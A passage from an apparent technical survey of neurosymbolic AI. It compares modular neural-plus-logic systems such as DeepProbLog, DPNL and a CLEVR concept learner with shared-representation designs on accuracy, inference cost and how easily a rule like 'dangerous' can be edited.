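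A parser, which is also a neural network, translates the question into a program. For the example, the program finds green cubes, finds red objects to the left of them, looks up their shape and compares it with the purple object's. An executor follows these steps exactly, but it keeps a probability for every object instead of deciding which ones qualify. In a scene with four objects, the step "find green cubes" might return (0.02, 0.95, 0.01, 0.03). Because these probabilities are not rounded to 0 or 1, training can use a wrong answer to correct the concept vectors. The parser outputs a discrete program, so it learns by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

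Objects and concepts therefore share vector spaces, much as pictures and captions do in a dual encoder, while the logic operates outside those spaces. For each concept in the program, the logic receives one probability per object or pair of objects. The program cannot use objects that the detector missed or properties that its language has no operation for.

The concept learner did much better than MAC and TbD, two neural networks designed for such questions, when all three were trained on a tenth of the images, but no better when they were trained on the full set.

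| System | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, 10% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Concept learner | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| MAC | 98.9% | 67.3% |
| TbD | 99.1% | 54.2% |

The concept learner's detector had also learned from 4,000 scenes with labelled objects. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because giving MAC and TbD the outlines of the objects raised their accuracy by only about one percentage point.

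The system also handled larger scenes and longer questions well. After training on short questions about fewer than six objects, it answered questions without those limits with 98.8% accuracy, compared with 91.9% for TbD. Both systems' parsers had already learned from the full range of questions, so this tested perception and execution.

New combinations of colour and shape were harder. In one version of CLEVR, cubes have four colours and cylinders have the other four during training, and the colours are swapped for the test. With ordinary training, the concept learner began to recognise shapes by their colours and did poorly on the swapped set. It reached 98.9% only when Mao and colleagues used pretrained attribute networks and kept them fixed. An exact program can combine Red and Cube correctly, but perception still has to separate the two concepts. On real photographs, the concept learner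 performed only about as well as ordinary networks.

### Language models with solvers and proof checkers

A language model can write the formulas itself. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2025) reviews systems including Logic-LM, in which a language model translates a question into a formal language and a solver works out the answer. Suppose a user writes, "Anything hot is dangerous, and so is anything sharp that a child can reach. The knife is sharp, but it's on a high shelf. Is it dangerous?" The model has to produce the definition of "dangerous" and the facts Sharp(knife) and not WithinReach(knife). The user didn't say whether the knife is hot, so the model also has to either add that it isn't or leave this out. If it's left out, the solver can't determine whether the knife is dangerous.

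From there on the reasoning is exact, but the solver can't detect a bad translation. If the model mistakenly writes "(Hot or Sharp) and WithinReach", the formula is still valid, and a hot stove out of reach counts as safe. The solver receives only the formal text, without the user's wording or any doubt the model had about it. For questions about pictures, a network still has to supply the facts. In LEFT, another system in the review, a language model writes a logical program, which then runs on a network's scores for objects and relations.

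In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, Mättas, Järv and Tammet count a language model's written reasoning as symbolic only if a program executes or checks it.

Proof checkers do this for mathematics. Lean, the best known, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and from results already proved. The language model writes the statement and the proof in Lean's language, and if Lean rejects them, the model can revise what failed. The model's mistakes therefore don't make the accepted proofs less reliable.

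This kind of modular system produced some of the strongest results of autumn 2026. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version of the proof followed a day later, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Both came with Lean versions, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

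Research-level mathematics evidently doesn't require the neural and logical parts to share a representation, since formal text is enough to connect them. It's less clear how much the proof checker helped find these proofs. For local smoothing, the Lean version came after the proof.

Mathematics also avoids the hardest part of the kitchen problem. VP ≠ VNP concerns the permanent, a number calculated from the entries of a matrix, and the permanent's definition in Lean is complete without any perceptual data. "Sharp" has no such definition, so Lean could verify that a sharp knife within reach is dangerous under the rule, but not that a picture shows a sharp knife. In mathematics, people still have to check whether the formal statement matches the conjecture they had in mind.

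### Why exact inference is so expensive

To find the probability that a formula φ is true, DeepProbLog adds up the weights of all its satisfying interpretations. This is called weighted model counting:

WMC(φ) = Σ_ω Π_l w(l)

The sum runs over the interpretations ω that satisfy φ, and the product multiplies the probabilities w(l) of the statements in ω, each of which is either true or false. The sum has five terms for Dangerous, and can have up to 2ⁿ terms with n such statements.

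A long sum can be easy to compute if there is a shortcut, but there is evidence against a general shortcut here. If every probability is 1/2, each interpretation weighs 1/2ⁿ, so multiplying the sum by 2ⁿ gives the number of satisfying interpretations. For Dangerous, this is 5/8 × 8 = 5. Any method for exact weighted model counting can therefore count the solutions of any logical formula. That problem is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as completed Sudokus or workable timetables. Weighted model counting is therefore #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as all of these counting problems.

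Approximation doesn't remove the difficulty. Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, point out that it is NP-hard even to guarantee a small relative error with high probability. An estimate within 10% of the true value has to be 0 when a formula has no solution and above 0 when it has one, so it would settle whether a solution exists. They also show that the derivatives needed for training are as hard as the probabilities:

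∂WMC(φ)/∂w(x) = WMC(φ with x true) − WMC(φ with x false)

With probabilities of 0.8 for Sharp and 0.7 for WithinReach, the derivative of Dangerous with respect to Hot is 1 − 0.56 = 0.44.

Random sampling can produce very few useful samples early in training. Suppose two four-digit numbers are labelled with their sum, 3916, and the network is still guessing the digits. Only 3,917 of the 100 million digit combinations give that sum, so about one random sample in 25,500 is useful. Maene and colleagues found that derivatives estimated by sampling became accurate for this task only after about 700 training steps, when the network was already fairly confident.

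T-norms, which Logic Tensor Networks use, take time proportional to the length of the formula. Maene and colleagues used cosine similarity to measure how closely the derivatives of t-norms match those of exact probabilities. The product rule scored 0.92 on a set of rules for self-driving cars, but only 0.54 to 0.64 on problems from model-counting competitions. The minimum rule scored 0.19 on the driving rules and about 0.1 on the competition problems. On 33 easier competition problems, which exact solvers handle easily, none of the fast approximations could reliably make the formula likely to be true. T-norms are therefore a risky substitute for exact probabilities when the rules are complicated.

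### Circuits and partial searches

Many real formulas are much easier than the worst case. Knowledge compilation exploits this by rewriting a formula so that alternatives joined by "or" can't be true together, and parts joined by "and" have no statements in common. "Hot or (Sharp and WithinReach)" breaks the first condition, because a knife can be hot, sharp and within reach all at once. "Hot or (not Hot and Sharp and WithinReach)" means the same thing and meets both conditions, so each "or" can become an addition and each "and" a multiplication.

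Evaluating the resulting circuit takes time proportional to its size, and the system can reuse the circuit for every photograph. Compilation is now the hard step, and the circuit can be exponentially larger than the formula. In DeepProbLog's one-digit task, preparing a circuit took about 0.01 seconds, and running the network and the circuit took 0.002. In the poker game, these times were 1.3 and 0.05 seconds. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) arranges circuits in layers that graphics processors can evaluate in parallel. This speeds up evaluation by several orders of magnitude but does not make compilation easier.

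*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) avoids building the whole circuit. Its method fixes the truth value of one statement at a time and checks whether the answer is already settled. With probabilities of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7 for Hot, Sharp and WithinReach, it might fix Hot first and then Sharp. If Hot is true, the object is dangerous regardless of the other two statements, which settles 0.3 of the probability. If Hot and Sharp are both false, the object is safe, which settles another 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The probability of danger must then lie between 0.3 and 0.86. The system can stop there with a guaranteed range, or check WithinReach and get the exact value, 0.69.

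The next table compares methods on adding two numbers of the given length. Each cell shows accuracy and reasoning time per training example. A-NeSI trains a neural network to predict the result of inference, and the table shows one of its three versions.

| Method | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 91.0%, 0.48 s | too slow | too slow | too slow |
| DPNL, exact | 91.0%, 0.03 s | 87.4%, 0.48 s | 83.2%, 6.1 s | too slow |
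| DPNL, stopped early | 91.2%, 0.006 s | 86.4%, 0.03 s | 82.7%, 0.27 s | 72.3%, 1.9 s |
| A-NeSI | 89.5%, 0.02 s | 77.1%, 0.02 s | 65.8%, 0.03 s | 70.2%, 0.03 s |

Exact reasoning became more than ten times slower with each extra digit, while A-NeSI's running time hardly changed. A-NeSI's accuracy was lower because of the short training used here, and its developers reported 92.6% for four digits after much longer training. For eight digits, all methods trained for longer, and the accuracy of the early-stopping method varied greatly between runs.

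Training time also depends on the software. Sinha and colleagues tested several systems on the question "Is there a red shape above a blue circle?" DeepProbLog took 755 milliseconds per training example, while Scallop, which can use only the most probable proofs, took 13.

### Training without differentiating the logic

Marra and colleagues call it a misconception that the logical part has to be differentiable. Training requires a way to work out how the network's outputs should change, but differentiating the logic is only one such way. In DPNL, ordinary, non-differentiable code determines which interpretations count. The final probability is still a sum of products of the network's outputs, so it can be differentiated with respect to them.

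In *EM-NeSy*, Seibt, De Raedt and Marra (2026) use the logic to produce labels instead. For the two images that add up to 1, the explanation 0 + 1 has a probability of 0.48 and 1 + 0 has 0.02. Given that the sum is 1, these become 0.48/0.50 = 0.96 and 0.02/0.50 = 0.04. The first image gets the label "0 with probability 0.96, 1 with probability 0.04", and the network trains on it like any other label, so no derivative passes through the logic.

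If the inference is exact, this gives the same correction as differentiating the whole system. For example, the first image has a 0.8 probability of being a 0. With respect to that probability, the usual loss, −log 0.50, has a derivative of −0.6/0.50 = −1.2, and the loss on the new label has a derivative of −0.96/0.8 = −1.2.

The method saves time and memory when the inference takes many steps. For 15-digit numbers, training took 2.0 minutes instead of 7.9, with similar accuracy. For 100-digit numbers, peak memory fell from 91 to 36 gigabytes, though both versions got only about a tenth of the sums right.

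The labels can be no better than the inference that produces them. When Seibt and colleagues kept only the most likely explanation, average accuracy on four-digit numbers fell from 93% to 33%. An approximate method that worked on 4 × 4 Sudoku grids failed completely on 9 × 9 grids.

A system can treat the logic as a black box and learn from sampled guesses. Valentin and colleagues tested this on leaf classification, where a fixed decision tree identifies the species from the leaf's margin, shape and texture. One sampling method reached 79.6% accuracy, close to the 80.8% of exact inference, but another did no better than chance.

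### Comparing modular and shared designs

Most of these experiments compare a modular system with an ordinary network that has no rules, so they don't show whether a shared representation would do as well. A few comparisons come closer, including one on judging whether a 4 × 4 grid of digit images is a valid Sudoku. Exact DPNL, which uses probabilities, reached 91.2%, and NeuPSL, which uses graded truth values, reached 89.7%, a difference within the variation between runs. An ordinary network scored 51.5%, about the same as guessing. The advantage came much more from having the rules than from the choice between probabilities and graded truth values.

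The vector system of Hersche and colleagues also beat a network that used symbolic search on Raven's puzzles, but the two systems differ in more than how they represent symbols. The main tests of Logical Neural Networks used no photographs, so they aren't evidence about whether to keep perception and logic separate.

There is good evidence that keeping perception and logic separate reduces the data needed by small networks that start with little knowledge. The reduction would probably be smaller for current pretrained models, which can already recognise digits and colours without any examples of the task.

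A modular system is easier to inspect, within limits. A person can read that the network gave 0.8 for Sharp and 0.7 for WithinReach, see how the rule produces 0.69, and correct a wrong value. Marra and colleagues note that such an explanation is faithful to the logical calculation but doesn't show how the network arrived at 0.8. Concept bottlenecks also leave the network's concept values unexplained.

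A separate logical part can also enforce a rule. If a robot must not hand a dangerous object to a child, a program can block the action whenever Dangerous is true. This is called shielding. Unlike a penalty during training, it guarantees that the rule holds. The guarantee applies only to the network's output, however, so the shield won't stop the robot from handing over a knife that the network wrongly classifies as blunt.

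### Dropping "within reach" from the definition

Suppose the child learns to climb, and the parents decide that sharp objects are dangerous wherever they are. The new definition is

Dangerous(x) if and only if Hot(x) or Sharp(x)

In a modular system, someone can delete the WithinReach condition and the program recompiles the rule without retraining the network. For the object with probabilities 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7, the probability of danger rises from 0.69 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. Of the eight combinations of Hot, Sharp and WithinReach, only "cold, sharp and out of reach" gets a different answer. The new rule classifies the knife on the high shelf as dangerous and still classifies the toy as safe.

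All this assumes that the network's Sharp predicate detects sharp objects. If the network learned only from labels for Dangerous, it may have swapped Sharp and WithinReach, which made no difference under the old definition. After the edit, the program would call the toy dangerous, because it is within reach, and the knife on the high shelf safe. Even without a swap, the edit exposes errors that used to be harmless. If the network classifies a wooden spoon on the shelf as sharp, the program now raises a false alarm, which it did not do before the edit.

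In a shared space, the work needed to change a definition depends on where the definition is stored. If a designer set the weights by hand, changing a few of them is enough. In a Logic Tensor Network, the formula is just as easy to edit, but the network that predicts Dangerous has to be retrained with the new formula. Retraining is unnecessary if the system instead calculates Dangerous from the formula each time, as a modular system would.

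It is harder if the network learned Dangerous from labelled photographs. Someone first has to find every picture of a cold, sharp object out of reach and change its label. Retraining may then alter more than the definition. Take a space with one axis each for Hot, Sharp and WithinReach, in which an object counts as dangerous if

2 × Hot + Sharp + WithinReach ≥ 2

The knife on the shelf is at (0, 1, 0) and scores 1. Ideally, training would replace the formula with Hot + Sharp ≥ 1, but it could instead keep the formula and move the knife. The shortest move that raises its score to 2 takes it to about (0.33, 1.17, 0.17). The knife now counts as dangerous, but it also looks warmer and closer to the child. Every other concept that depends on heat or reach may change too, so someone would have to retest them.

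Results from the closest measurements are mixed. Reusing DeepProbLog's digit network under a new rule worked well, but in the ambulance test by Bortolotti and colleagues, where DeepProbLog had learned the wrong concepts, changing the rule lowered its score. When Sakata and colleagues edited the internals of language models to move an item to a new category, the item's higher categories changed correctly only some of the time.

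Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu argue in *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025) that keeping concepts separate lets a system learn or adjust one without retuning the rest. The earlier concept learner offers some support, with a modest advantage over two networks that lacked separate concepts. Mao and colleagues trained it without any purple objects and then gave it 100 pictures that contained them. It correctly answered 93.9% of questions about scenes with purple objects, compared with about 89% and 88% for the two networks.

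### What a unified representation could still add

Zhang and Sheng argue for a unified representation because it avoids translation, loses less information and lets the neural and symbolic parts learn from each other. Joint learning has clear benefits, but it doesn't require a unified representation. DeepProbLog and the concept learner both improve their perception using only final answers, and Marra and colleagues note that proof checkers can supply training signals for language models.

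In DeepProbLog, translation takes almost no time because it passes on just ten probabilities, while inference is slow. Calculating with vectors can speed up inference, as it did for Hersche and colleagues on the most crowded Raven's puzzles, though not in every layout.

The argument about lost information is plausible but has the least direct evidence. The concept learner's unremarkable results on real photographs are consistent with it, since a short list of concepts leaves out much of what a photograph shows, but its parser or detector could also have caused them. A designer can often keep a particular detail by having the network pass on more information. If a later rule depends on how far the knife is from the child, the network can report the distance in centimetres, and the program can decide what counts as within reach. This works for details the designer anticipated. A shared space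 might keep the others too, though the logic would still need a way to find them.
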